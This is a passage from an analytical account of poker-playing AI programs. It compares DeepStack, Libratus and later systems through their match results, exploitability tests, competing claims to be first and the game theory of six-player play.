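A win rate depends on the opponent as much as on the winner, so DeepStack was not necessarily the stronger program, even though its margin was more than three times as large as Libratus's. Because neither program was designed to exploit its opponents' weaknesses, each one's winnings depended largely on how many mistakes the humans made.

Libratus played specialists who could spend weeks looking for its flaws together, while DeepStack faced a mixed group who played alone and mostly gave up early. Of those who finished all 3,000 hands against DeepStack, the five who did best lost an average of 142 mbb per hand, almost the same as the four specialists lost to Libratus. This comparison isn't fair either, because it selects DeepStack's opponents by their results, but it shows how easily the choice of opponents could account for the whole difference between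 the programs' win rates.

Margins between humans vary just as much. Ganzfried mentions two challenge matches of 15,000 hands each, in which Kim beat Nick Frame by 139 mbb per hand and Polk beat Ben Sulsky by 247. These margins can't reliably show whether Kim or Polk was better, because they played different opponents and 15,000 hands are too few to measure an edge precisely.

### What "superhuman" means here

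Moravčík and colleagues called DeepStack "expert-level" in the title of their paper, while Brown and Sandholm called Libratus "superhuman". Both descriptions fit the evidence reasonably well. DeepStack beat a varied group of professionals by a wide margin, but it never played the leading specialists. Some later evidence also counts against rating it above expert level. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) found that their reimplementation of DeepStack lost to Slumbot, an older abstraction program, though a copy may be weaker than the original.

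For Libratus, "superhuman" means that it would be expected to beat top human players in the long run, though it would still lose often in the short run. At a win rate of 147 mbb per hand, with the amount of luck that the p-value implies, the four humans together would finish ahead on about one day in five.

Calling Libratus superhuman doesn't mean that it played perfectly, since a match can't measure exploitability. In 20 days, four specialists failed to find a weakness large enough to win with, but Libratus was changing every night. A longer match against a fixed version would have been a harder test.

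The result also applies to only one format, in which two players each start every hand with 200 big blinds. Eric Hollreiser, a spokesman for the online poker company PokerStars, told Financial Advisor that this was "far, far removed from the reality of what happens at tables". He had a commercial reason to play down the threat, but most poker does involve more than two players and stacks that change from hand to hand. Sandholm, by contrast, said that the best AI had now surpassed the best humans at strategic reasoning with imperfect information. The match supports that claim only for heads-up no-limit hold'em, the one game it tested.

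## Which team was first, and which program was stronger?

DeepStack was the first program known to beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em, and Libratus was the first known to beat leading specialists in the game, so both teams had grounds for their claims to be first. It is harder to say which program played better, because the two never played each other and their designers tested them in very different ways.

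### The order of events

Nobody disputes the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2016 | DeepStack's matches against professionals begin |
| 12 December 2016 | DeepStack's matches end |
| Early January 2017 | The DeepStack team releases its paper as a preprint |
| 11 January 2017 | Libratus's match against four specialists begins |
| 30 January 2017 | Libratus wins |
| 2 March 2017 | *Science* publishes the DeepStack paper online |
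| December 2017 | *Science* publishes the Libratus paper online |

DeepStack finished its match 49 days before Libratus. Alberta's lead is 65 days measured from the first hand of each match, and more than nine months measured from publication in *Science*. The publication gap exaggerates the lead, because Carnegie Mellon's result was public as soon as the match ended, and Moravčík and colleagues could already cite a workshop paper by Brown and Sandholm on the method behind it in their own *Science* paper.

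These dates show when each team tested its program against people, not when the program became good enough to win. Carnegie Mellon was still computing when it announced its match, so Libratus may not have been ready much earlier. But no one tried either program against the other's opponents, in November or in January.

### Two claims to be first

A month after Libratus won, Alberta claimed in *Skill Trumps Luck* (2017), Amii's press release for the *Science* paper, that DeepStack was "the first computer program to beat professional players" at heads-up no-limit hold'em. In a short paper the same year, Brown and Sandholm called Libratus "the first—and so far only—AI to defeat top human professionals" at the same game.

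Both statements can be true, because the second includes the word "top". Each team also acknowledged the other's result. Moravčík and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that Libratus had beaten four heads-up specialists "subsequent to our study". Brown and Sandholm wrote in their *Science* paper that DeepStack had beaten professionals, but that these were not specialists in the two-player game. Just after Libratus's win, Financial Advisor called the question of who was first "a matter of debate", but the debate was about how good the human opponents had to be.

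Alberta's standard is clearer but lower. The self-described professionals in its study included some very weak players, and an older program might have beaten the same group. Claudico's defeat in 2015 doesn't rule this out, because Claudico lost to specialists. Alberta was the first to show that a program could beat professionals at this game, but its program may not have been the first that could.

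Carnegie Mellon's standard is higher and vaguer. Brown and Sandholm describe all four of their opponents as top-10 specialists, but Polk's ranking was subjective and two years old by the time of the match. Still, the four were much closer to the top of the game than most of DeepStack's opponents. Games researchers have also tended to date the milestone from victory over the best players, and by that convention Libratus was first. Brown and Sandholm place it in the line of programs that beat top humans at checkers, chess and Go.

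The claim to be first also depends on the words "no-limit", because Alberta's program Polaris had already beaten professionals at the fixed-bet game in 2008.

The 49 days are therefore a weak measure of how far one project led the other. They separate two different achievements, and either program might have been able to match the other's result on the date the other achieved it.

### How hard was DeepStack to exploit?

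Apart from the matches against people, Alberta's main evidence of DeepStack's strength is its result against local best response (LBR), a test opponent that had won thousands of mbb per hand from older programs. LBR has access to the program's probabilities, and it values each option as if no further betting followed.

Suppose the pot holds 1,000 chips and LBR can check or bet 1,000. LBR's cards beat the program's range 40 percent of the time, so checking is worth 400 chips. If LBR bets, the program folds half its range, and LBR's cards beat the other half only a quarter of the time. The bet wins 1,000 chips half the time. When the program calls, LBR wins 2,000 a quarter of the time and otherwise loses 1,000, for an average loss of 250. The bet is worth 500 − 125 = 375 chips, so LBR checks.

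Now suppose the program folds 60 percent of its range instead, and LBR still wins a quarter of the time when called. The bet is worth 600 − 100 = 500 chips, so LBR makes it. In the simple bluffing example at the start of this account, the right response to a pot-sized bet is to fold half the time. LBR profits here because the program folds more often than that.

Lisý and Bowling found that LBR often does better with fewer options, because it is greedy. If it can bet early, it bets before it has much information about the opponent's cards, or makes the opponent fold when the pot would have grown. The DeepStack team therefore ran the test in several forms, some of which made LBR call until the later rounds. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb per hand, so a minus sign means LBR lost. Hyperborean was Alberta's own competition program.

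| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, flop only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 983 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 1,227 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 847 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 | −602 |

The three competition programs each lost between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb per hand in the form of the test where they did worst. DeepStack won in all four forms, by more than the margin of error. The flop-only test is the most telling because DeepStack relies most heavily on its neural networks on the flop. Moravčík and colleagues also varied the bets DeepStack considered for its own next action, from one pot-sized bet plus all-in to four bet sizes. LBR lost between 383 and 479 mbb per hand each time, so the short list of bets did not create an obvious weakness.

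#### What a lower bound cannot show

LBR can prove that a program is exploitable, but a program that beats LBR may still be exploitable. For example, Lisý and Bowling tested a four-action program that kept every card distinct. A perfect opponent limited to the same actions could beat it by 90 mbb per hand. LBR, using those actions in the last two rounds, lost to it by 536 mbb per hand, a result more than 600 mbb per hand worse than the perfect opponent's.

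LBR can even underestimate how much a player who always calls can lose. When LBR could bet from the first round, it went all-in as soon as it was ahead and won only 34 big blinds per hand, where a perfect opponent would win 50. It won close to 50 once the researchers made it wait until the third round to bet.

So DeepStack's results don't establish its true exploitability, which could be a few mbb per hand or several hundred. A cleverer opponent might find a flaw that LBR can't. A larger loss for LBR also doesn't mean that a program is harder to exploit, since the size of the loss depends on how badly LBR plays in that setting.

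The test is also a poor guide to who would win a match. In each program's worst setting, LBR won over 700 mbb per hand less from Act1 than from Slumbot, yet Act1 finished behind Slumbot in the 2016 competition. Still, LBR found large flaws in every abstraction-based program that Lisý and Bowling tested, and it found none in DeepStack.

### Libratus against the 2016 champion

Carnegie Mellon measured strength by playing programs against each other, using its own 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, as the benchmark. Lisý and Bowling had hoped to run LBR on Baby Tartanian8 too. They approached the developers of all three leading entries, but only two could take part before the deadline.

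Brown and Sandholm played four versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its rarest actions | +18 ± 21 |
| Subgame solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | +59 ± 28 |
| Subgame solving as used against the humans | +63 ± 28 |

Libratus kept nearly all of its gain from subgame solving even when it used only bet sizes already included in Baby Tartanian8's strategy. Using other bet sizes added only 4 mbb, far less than the margin of error. Most of the improvement presumably came from playing the last two rounds with exact cards instead of grouping similar hands.

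A margin of 63 mbb per hand is large for a match between programs. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by 12 and 24. But a program can rise in the rankings while moving further from an equilibrium, as the second row of the table illustrates. When a program drops actions that it would take only rarely, it tends to do better against opponents that don't adapt. It also becomes more predictable, which, according to Brown and Sandholm, makes it more exploitable.

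The margin is also hard to relate to human play. Baby Tartanian8 lost less than half as much to Libratus as the four specialists did, but that doesn't mean it would have beaten them, because results against a common opponent only roughly predict how two players would do against each other.

### The match that was never played

Brown and Sandholm complained in *Science* that nobody had shown DeepStack beating an earlier leading program. In their online question session in December 2017, a reader asked whether Libratus would play "the Canadian poker AI". They answered that Baby Tartanian8 had been available for benchmarking while DeepStack was playing its human opponents, and that the DeepStack team had refused a match between the two programs that they had "again offered" that month. They saw "no indication" that DeepStack was even the second-best program for the game.

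This is one side's account of a dispute between rivals, and it gives no reason for the refusal. Moravčík and colleagues had argued in their paper that matches between programs are a poor guide to exploitability, which they wanted to reduce. They gave the example of an equilibrium player in Rock-Paper-Scissors, who only breaks even against someone who almost always plays Rock. That is a sound reason not to treat a match as the main test, but a weaker reason not to play one at all, particularly when challenging the other program required no supercomputer time.

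Sandholm and Brown's conclusion is fair if only matches between programs count, but it leaves out LBR. DeepStack passed that test, on which its predecessors lose thousands of mbb per hand, and this is at least some evidence of its quality.

They did not offer a match against Libratus, which would have tested directly which program was stronger. More matches between programs would be "quite expensive", they wrote, and they saw no point after beating the best earlier program and top specialists. The computing required was substantial but perhaps not prohibitive. Libratus's subgame solving used about 3 million core hours, or roughly 25 for each of the 120,000 hands in its match. With AIVAT's correction for luck, 3,000 hands had been enough to measure DeepStack's edge over most of its opponents to within 100 or 150 mbb, so 12,000 hands might have halved that margin to 50 or 75 mbb. That would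 have taken around 300,000 core hours, a little over 1 percent of what the Libratus project had already used. Fewer hands might have been enough, since AIVAT can correct for luck in both players' choices when both are programs.

Neither team had much to gain from a match between the two programs. Libratus already held the stronger title, and the claims in DeepStack's *Science* paper did not depend on beating another program.

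### Rebuilding DeepStack

Other researchers later tried to measure DeepStack's strength by rebuilding it, but they had to work from the published description. According to *OpenHoldem* (2020), which presents a set of poker programs for researchers to test against, the DeepStack team released teaching code for the toy game Leduc hold'em but neither the training code nor the trained networks for the full game.

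*Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known attempt to reproduce DeepStack. Brown was a co-author. The copy looked faithful in several respects. It played its opening hands much as DeepStack had in the published records, and its flop and turn networks were somewhat more accurate than the originals. It also won 536 mbb per hand from LBR in the fold-or-call setting, where DeepStack had won 428.

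It then lost by 63 ± 40 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands to Slumbot, which plays entirely from a stored strategy and won the 2018 competition. Zarick and colleagues call the margin considerable, but their ± is one standard error. The 95 percent interval runs from a loss of about 141 mbb per hand to a gain of about 15, so it just includes an even match.

The copy also solved hands from the turn differently from the original, which could matter. DeepStack's designers never published the details of how it grouped river holdings at this step, so Zarick and colleagues stopped the calculation at the river and used their own neural network for the rest.

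*OpenHoldem* also describes a copy of DeepStack, which beat Slumbot by 103 mbb per hand over 100,000 hands. The paper says its results are similar to those of Zarick and colleagues and that this confirms the copy is correct. But Zarick and colleagues' copy lost to Slumbot, and the two results differ by 166 mbb per hand.

A further experiment suggests how such a gap could arise. A version of the *OpenHoldem* copy beat Slumbot by 93 mbb per hand when it ran 1,000 rounds of CFR for each decision, but lost by 224 when it ran 500. That difference is more than twice the margin by which Libratus beat the four specialists. More training examples for the flop network also made the copy stronger. We therefore can't tell from a copy that differs from DeepStack in a few such details whether the original would have won or lost.

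#### Slumbot as a yardstick

Slumbot is a doubtful measure in any case. The *OpenHoldem* researchers also wrote a rule-based program, drawing on the knowledge of skilled players in their group, and it beat Slumbot by 57 mbb per hand. This did not surprise them, since tests with LBR had already shown how exploitable programs like Slumbot are. In *DecisionHoldem* (2022), a program of the same name beat Slumbot by more than 730 mbb per hand over about 20,000 hands, only slightly less than Slumbot would have lost by folding every hand.

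A program can win heavily against an opponent with flaws that large if it happens to exploit them. The same program also beat the *OpenHoldem* copy of DeepStack by over 700 mbb per hand, but in only about 2,000 hands. If luck affected the results as much as it did in DeepStack's matches against professionals, the 95 percent interval for a match this short would be about 1,000 mbb per hand either way.

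#### A stronger program of the same kind

Zarick and colleagues then improved their copy of DeepStack into a program called Supremus, which kept the same basic design. They trained its turn network on 20 million situations instead of 10 million and its flop network on 5 million instead of 1 million. The flop network's error on new situations was about a third of DeepStack's. Supremus also considered six bet sizes besides all-in for its next action, and its solver ran more than six times as fast on the flop.

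Under the same time limits as DeepStack, Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 ± 44 mbb per hand, four standard errors from zero. That was 239 mbb per hand better than the copy's result. Even allowing for Slumbot's flaws, such a large improvement between two closely related programs suggests that DeepStack's method still had much room for improvement in 2016.

Zarick and colleagues also report that LBR lost 951 mbb per hand to Supremus, and they treat this as evidence of lower exploitability. The result doesn't support that conclusion because, as the four-action program showed, once LBR is losing, the size of its loss doesn't indicate how much a better opponent could win.

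### No common opponent

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduces ReBeL, a later poker program that Brown also worked on. A table in the paper lists ReBeL's results alongside those of earlier programs, which makes the gap in the evidence easy to see. The figures are each program's winnings in mbb per hand, and the ± is again one standard error.

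| Program | Slumbot | Baby Tartanian8 | LBR | Top humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | – | – | 383 ± 112 | – |
| Libratus | – | 63 ± 14 | – | 147 ± 39 |
| ReBeL | 45 ± 5 | 9 ± 4 | 881 ± 94 | 165 ± 69 |

No column has a figure for both DeepStack and Libratus. The table omits the 33 professionals who played against DeepStack, following Carnegie Mellon's view that they were not top players. Libratus has no LBR result. Running the test would have taken a lot of computation, because LBR needs the program's response to every bet LBR considers, and Libratus used 50 supercomputer nodes for each hand.

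Even if DeepStack and Libratus had played a common opponent, the results might not have shown which was stronger, because one opponent, human or machine, is too little to rank two programs on. Libratus won seven times as much from Baby Tartanian8 as ReBeL did, so by that measure Libratus is clearly stronger. The order is reversed against Dong Kim, the one person who played both. ReBeL beat him by 165 ± 69 over 7,500 hands, and Libratus by 29 ± 78. Luck could account for the reversal, since both ranges are wide.

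Libratus was probably the stronger player in January 2017. It had beaten the reigning computer champion and a team of specialists, and DeepStack had played neither. The main evidence for DeepStack is its LBR result, which strongly suggests that it lacked the large flaws of older programs. But that result can't show that DeepStack was less exploitable than Libratus, because nobody published the same test for both. Libratus also had 50 supercomputer nodes and a detailed stored strategy, while DeepStack ran on one gaming graphics card. These resources probably gave Libratus some extra strength, but only a match between the two could have shown how much.

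## Why did two teams get there at the same time?

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that researchers who don't know of each other's work very often make the same discovery. He thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. If that explains the poker case, both teams should have built on the same published work and aimed at the same goal.

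Ideas may also have passed privately between the teams, in which case their programs should share features that nobody had published. Or the two projects may have finished in the same winter largely by luck.

### A common stock of algorithms

Both groups had worked on poker for years, Alberta since the early 1990s. Sandholm told Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that he began working on the game about 12 years before Libratus's match and did not then expect a computer to beat the best players in his lifetime. By 2016 the two groups were using much the same methods.

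| Published | Method | Origin | Role in DeepStack | Role in Libratus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | CFR | Alberta | Basis of the solver | Basis of the blueprint and the solver |
| 2009 | Monte Carlo CFR | Alberta | – | Computed the blueprint |
| 2014 | CFR+ | Oskari Tammelin | Blended with CFR | Solved subgames during play |
| 2014 | Safe re-solving | Alberta | Used in modified form | Starting point for its safe solving |
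| 2015 | Endgame solving in large games (unsafe) | Carnegie Mellon | – | First solve in the third round |
| 2016 | Max-margin | Prague | Rejected after early tests | Basis of its main theorem |

CFR+, the fast variant of CFR that Alberta used for its near-perfect fixed-bet program Cepheus, came from outside both universities. Schmid calls its inventor, Tammelin, a "hobbyist scientist". In *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014), Tammelin thanks Michael Bowling of Alberta for advice.

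The main change in CFR+ is small. It resets every negative total regret to zero, so the program returns to a previously bad action after a single good round. Under ordinary CFR, an action that does badly early on can build up a total regret of, say, −100. If the action later gains 10 per round, the program needs more than ten rounds before it tries the action again.

Tammelin found that this typically made the calculation at least ten times faster. The many zeros also make the stored numbers easier to compress, which mattered for a program as large as Cepheus. One of Tammelin's tests was a no-limit hold'em subgame starting on the flop, the kind of problem that Libratus and DeepStack later had to solve during play. Libratus used CFR+ to solve subgames, and DeepStack used a blend of CFR and CFR+, according to *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018).

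The idea of solving the end of a hand separately was much older. Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Endgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* traces the unsafe version to work at Alberta in 2003 and at Carnegie Mellon in 2006 and 2007. For about ten years, nobody could guarantee that the new strategy would be no worse than the old one, until Alberta did so with safe re-solving.

In 2016, Matej Moravčík, Martin Schmid and three colleagues then presented max-margin, a method designed to improve on the old strategy as much as possible instead of just matching it. Moravčík and Schmid went on to share first authorship of the DeepStack paper. Their group, which might have been a third contender, had largely merged with Alberta's.

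The Carnegie Mellon team openly built on the same work. One of Brown and Sandholm's methods, Reach-Maxmargin, adds credit for the opponent's earlier mistakes to Maxmargin, the Prague method. To solve it with CFR, they used a construction from the Prague paper. Earlier versions of the credit for mistakes had appeared in a 2009 paper by three Alberta researchers and a 2014 paper by Eric Jackson, who wrote Slumbot, but those versions were theoretically sound only when a program solved a single endgame.

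Fewer ideas went the other way, but DeepStack did draw on Carnegie Mellon's research. It sorts hands into groups to prepare the inputs for its neural networks, and Moravčík and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Andrew Gilpin, Sandholm and Troels Bjerre Sørensen among the sources for this step.

These shared techniques explain why the two programs resemble each other. CFR+ and safe re-solving both appeared in or shortly before 2014, so neither team could have built its program in this form much earlier. That still leaves two or three years in which either could have succeeded.

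Published methods alone were not enough. A member of Alberta's team wrote in IEEE Spectrum that several other competitors used CFR or similar algorithms. Jackson had published a method for solving endgames, but his program, Slumbot, still played entirely from a stored strategy. Alberta and Carnegie Mellon also had access to national computing facilities, which few independent programmers could match.

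### The competition both groups entered

The Annual Computer Poker Competition gave researchers a common version of the game and regular evidence of who was ahead. Alberta hosted the first in 2006. Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* reports that five teams entered and played only fixed-bet hold'em. Alberta won every match. The University of Alberta's *AAAI Computer Poker Championship* (2006) reports that Carnegie Mellon came third of four in the slower-paced event and lost to Alberta by 0.18 small bets per hand, or 180 mbb.

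In later years, organizers ranked the no-limit programs in two ways. The total bankroll event went to the program that won the most chips from the whole field, which favoured programs good at beating weak opponents. The instant runoff repeatedly eliminated the program with the lowest winnings, so the last programs left had to do well against strong opponents.

| Heads-up no-limit event | Alberta, runoff | Alberta, total | Carnegie Mellon, runoff | Carnegie Mellon, total |
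|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| 2011 | 1st | 3rd | – | – |
| 2012 | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| 2013 | 1st | 2nd | Joint 3rd | 3rd |
| 2014 | Joint 2nd | – | 1st | 1st |

A dash means the group did not finish in the top three. Alberta won four runoffs in a row before Carnegie Mellon overtook it in 2014. There was no competition in 2015, and Carnegie Mellon won both events again in 2016. So the two groups that beat professionals that winter were among the strongest in the field, and neither had been far ahead of the other for long.

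#### The fixed-bet game as a comparison

In fixed-bet hold'em, by contrast, Alberta reached both major milestones without a close rival. Its program Polaris narrowly lost to the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver in 2007, with one win, one draw and two losses. An improved Polaris played professionals in Las Vegas in 2008, winning three sessions, losing two and drawing one. It finished 195 big blinds ahead over 6,000 hands.

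In January 2015, Alberta announced that Cepheus had essentially solved the fixed-bet game. CFR had been public for more than seven years by then and CFR+ for about six months, but no other group announced a solution at the same time. Tammelin's direct involvement in Cepheus gave Alberta an advantage. Carnegie Mellon also seems to have been concentrating on no-limit poker, since all its top-three finishes from 2010 to 2014 were in no-limit events.

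This suggests that groups with shared methods finish close together only when they are trying to do the same thing. Alberta had entered no-limit events for years, but Cepheus removed the main remaining goal in the fixed-bet game. In September 2015 the competition's organizers decided that the fixed-bet events had "stagnated" and would run only if at least six teams were interested, as Kevin Waugh, the competition's chair, wrote in *Call for Participlation* (2015). The two-player no-limit event went ahead without that condition.

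The obvious next goal was to beat professionals at no-limit. Carnegie Mellon had already tried in May 2015, when Claudico lost to four specialists. The university's double win in 2014 had prompted it to set up that match, according to Spice (2016) in *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*. Moravčík and colleagues cite the defeat as evidence that programs based on abstraction lagged behind expert players.

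#### A contest that discouraged the winning method

The competition's rules made it difficult to solve subgames during play, so the competition doesn't explain why both teams chose that approach. Entrants ran their programs on rented machines that Waugh described as considerably less powerful than many desktop computers. Carnegie Mellon had to shrink its 2016 program to fit within 200 gigabytes of storage, which is why it was called *Baby* Tartanian8. Spice adds that the processing limit ruled out sophisticated calculation during a hand.

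A team that cared only about winning the competition therefore had good reason to keep improving its stored strategy, and this may be partly why Slumbot did so. Matches against people had no such limits, so Carnegie Mellon could use a supercomputer, and Alberta could use a graphics card and take several seconds per decision. The results of the following year's competition, announced in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh, 2017), do not include DeepStack, Libratus or either group's usual program names.

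### How much the teams knew of each other's work

Waugh is the clearest link between the two groups. He was on Alberta's competition team in 2008, according to the *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008), and helped develop the Monte Carlo CFR method that Libratus later used. He also co-wrote the DeepStack paper. In 2017 he, Sandholm and two others published a paper on solving games.

Waugh also ran the competition in 2016. The results announced in February put Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 third in the runoff, but somebody then noticed that the extra matches between the leading programs had all used the same sequence of cards. Waugh replayed those matches and, in *ACPC 2016* (2016), an announcement dated 26 August, moved Baby Tartanian8 up to first place. DeepStack's matches against professionals began less than 11 weeks later.

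The groups also met at a yearly workshop held with the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In his invitation to the 2017 workshop, *AAAI-17 Workshop on Computer Poker and Imperfect Information Games* (2016), Viliam Lisý, another DeepStack author, called it "the main forum" where people in the field met in person. AAAI's *Computer Poker and Imperfect Information Games* lists Carnegie Mellon's paper on nested solving and Alberta's papers on AIVAT and local best response.

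With so much contact, one team might have got the central idea from the other. The workshop in February 2017 came too late to matter, because both matches were already over. But Brown and Sandholm write that they submitted their paper on nested solving in October 2016 and posted a version on their websites at some point that year. Somebody in Alberta could have seen it before DeepStack's first match on 7 November.

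DeepStack's method probably did not come from the October submission. Solving the turn network's training examples took about ten days on processor cores, and training the network took another two. The team needed the finished turn network to solve the flop network's examples, which took about nine days if all 20 graphics cards ran continuously. Training the flop network took two more, for a total of about 23 days. Even if Carnegie Mellon submitted its paper on 1 October, Alberta would have had two weeks left to invent, test and prepare everything else. The website version is harder to rule out because Brown and Sandholm give no month for it.

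Alberta looks even less likely to have influenced Carnegie Mellon, which had submitted its nested-solving paper before DeepStack first played a professional and months before Alberta released its preprint.

Each team claimed to be earlier, but at different things. In a footnote to their paper on subgame solving, Brown and Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon say that DeepStack used a similar technique "following our study". The Alberta team, Moravčík and colleagues, say in their note that Libratus won its match after DeepStack had won its own.

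Moravčík and colleagues write that Carnegie Mellon developed its technique independently, and Brown and Sandholm say the same of Alberta in their *Science* paper. The two groups were rivals who disagreed about almost everything else and had little reason to be generous, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that they worked independently.

The designs also support them. Both use payments based on estimates, but a researcher could get to that idea from Alberta's 2014 paper by asking how to use safe re-solving against a bet that the stored strategy didn't include. Libratus doesn't use neural networks, Alberta's newest and least obvious idea, and DeepStack has nothing like Carnegie Mellon's self-improver.

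Informal influence is harder to rule out. Someone could have left a conversation at the February 2016 conference thinking that solving subgames repeatedly was worth trying, without having learned any details. But such a hint would have mattered less than in most fields, because anyone who read the published papers already knew that solving endgames was promising.

### Match dates and luck

Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the teams chose their dates or whether they knew of each other's plans. Both matches took months to prepare, which makes a last-minute race unlikely. Alberta had to recruit players from 17 countries, and Carnegie Mellon needed a casino, sponsors and most of a supercomputer.

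The conference calendar may have played a part, though this is only a guess. Libratus's match ended six days before Carnegie Mellon's workshop paper appeared, and researchers had announced the competition results at the same conference a year earlier. A team that wanted to present a new result there in February would naturally play its match in the preceding months, which would make two matches in one winter less of a coincidence.

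Carnegie Mellon's announcement could also have affected when Alberta released its preprint, which came out shortly before Libratus started to play. It couldn't have affected the result, since DeepStack had finished on 12 December.

A rough calculation shows how much luck the timing required. Suppose the methods and the goal ensured that each team would start its successful match at some random moment within a period of W days, independently of the other. The chance that the two starting dates fall within d days of each other is

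1 − (1 − d/W)².

The gap was 65 days. If each team was equally likely to finish at any time in a three-year period, the chance of a gap that small is about 12 percent. It rises to 32 percent for a one-year period and falls to 3.5 percent for ten years. Shared conditions therefore make the coincidence much less surprising, but two teams in the same position would more often have finished further apart. People also pay more attention to AI milestones when the dates are close, so this case was not chosen at random.

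Libratus could also have lost. Sandholm told Eadicicco that he had expected "a 50-50 chance" of beating the specialists, and gamblers were more pessimistic. After a loss, Carnegie Mellon might have needed a long time to try again, as it had taken 20 months to return after Claudico's defeat. DeepStack would then have looked like the only program that could beat professionals, perhaps until 2018, even though the two teams' methods would have been just as close.

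### What converged and what did not

Both teams arrived at solving the rest of a hand repeatedly during play. They used different methods for the first two rounds, where a program can't calculate every continuation in time. This difference seems to reflect what each group had available.

Carnegie Mellon had spent years producing large stored strategies. Libratus continued that work with new algorithms and, as Sandholm said in the university's announcement, far more computation than any previous poker program. Alberta borrowed the combination of search and neural networks that had recently succeeded in other games. Moravčík and colleagues mention two papers from 2016 that also applied deep learning to poker, but one method had no known theoretical guarantee and researchers had tried the other only in small games.

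Sandholm told Eadicicco that Libratus needed the new algorithms in all three of its modules to win. If so, subgame solving, the idea it shared with DeepStack, accounted for only part of its success, and the teams' near tie also depended on two quite different pieces of engineering being ready at about the same time. No published experiment tested Sandholm's claim against people. But subgame solving had turned an even contest with Baby Tartanian8 into a clear win, so it accounted for at least a large part of the improvement.

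Published methods and a common goal best explain why the two programs were similar at their core but differed elsewhere, and why both teams succeeded within about three years of the papers they relied on. Contact between the groups mostly spread knowledge that was already public or soon would be. It also took some luck for the gap to be 65 days rather than a year or more.

It is much harder to judge how much the methods mattered compared with the goal, because the same small community produced both. Alberta published most of the algorithms and hosted the first competition, and researchers presented new methods at the conference where the organizers announced the competition results. The fixed-bet game suggests that methods without a common goal were not enough, but this is only one comparison, and Alberta also had the advantage of working with the inventor of CFR+.

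## How does Pluribus play against five opponents, and how strong is the evidence?

DeepStack and Libratus both relied on a guarantee that holds only for two players, but most people play poker at bigger tables. Brown, who by then worked at Facebook, and Sandholm next built Pluribus to play the six-player game. *Science* published their paper on it online in July 2019. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, said in NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *No limit* that the step from two players to six "might seem incremental" but is "actually a big deal".

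The rules are the same as in the two-player game, but with more players. Each player starts every hand with 100 big blinds, half as many as in the matches against DeepStack and Libratus.

### Why the two-player theory stops working

When two people play for each other's money, one player's mistake always benefits the other, so a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average. With three or more players, one player's mistake can help a second at the expense of a third. The third player can therefore lose on average even while following an exact equilibrium strategy.

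Games with more than two players also pose a coordination problem. A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but the players don't need to agree on one, because a strategy from one equilibrium paired with a strategy from another is still an equilibrium. This isn't true of larger games, as Brown and Sandholm illustrate with the Lemonade Stand Game. Each player simultaneously picks a point on a ring, trying to get as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly.

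Suppose three players choose places on the ring, which is marked like a clock face. The first has in mind the equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and goes to 12. The second has in mind 1, 5 and 9 and goes to 5. The third has in mind 2, 6 and 10 and goes to 10. Each has followed an equilibrium, but the gaps between them are five, five and two hours, and the player at 12 would be better off at half past one. One player can't fix this by computing more, because the right choice depends on which equilibrium the others have in mind.

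Equilibria are also hard to find in games with more than two players. In 2019 nobody knew an efficient algorithm for finding one in two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game becomes one if you add a player who makes no decisions but pays or collects whatever makes the total zero. An efficient method for three-player zero-sum games would therefore solve the original two-player game too. According to Brown and Sandholm, the best algorithm guaranteed to find an equilibrium could handle only a handful of strategies per player.

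They therefore gave up equilibrium as the goal and aimed for a program that "empirically consistently defeats human opponents", including elite professionals. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which describes Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, also uses games against elite humans as its main test. Solly won 55 of 100 hands in one two-player version, which luck could easily explain. When the goal is to beat humans in practice, the matches are the only evidence of success, so they have to be long enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

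### A blueprint that forgets its early mistakes

Like Libratus, Pluribus starts from a blueprint computed with Monte Carlo CFR, but six copies of the program play each other instead of two. With six players, the average strategy is no longer guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. CFR still makes average regret shrink towards zero in any finite game, so in the long run the program does as well in self-play as the best single fixed strategy would have done. This guarantee doesn't directly extend to games against people.

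Ordinary CFR has the drawback that the first rounds of self-play, when everyone plays at random, stay in the regret totals for good. After T rounds, the first still makes up 1/T of the total. Pluribus uses Linear CFR, which multiplies the regrets from round t by t, so the share of the first round falls to

1 / (1 + 2 + … + T) = 2 / (T(T + 1)).

After 1,000 rounds, the first one counts for about one part in 500,000, compared with one in 1,000 under ordinary CFR.

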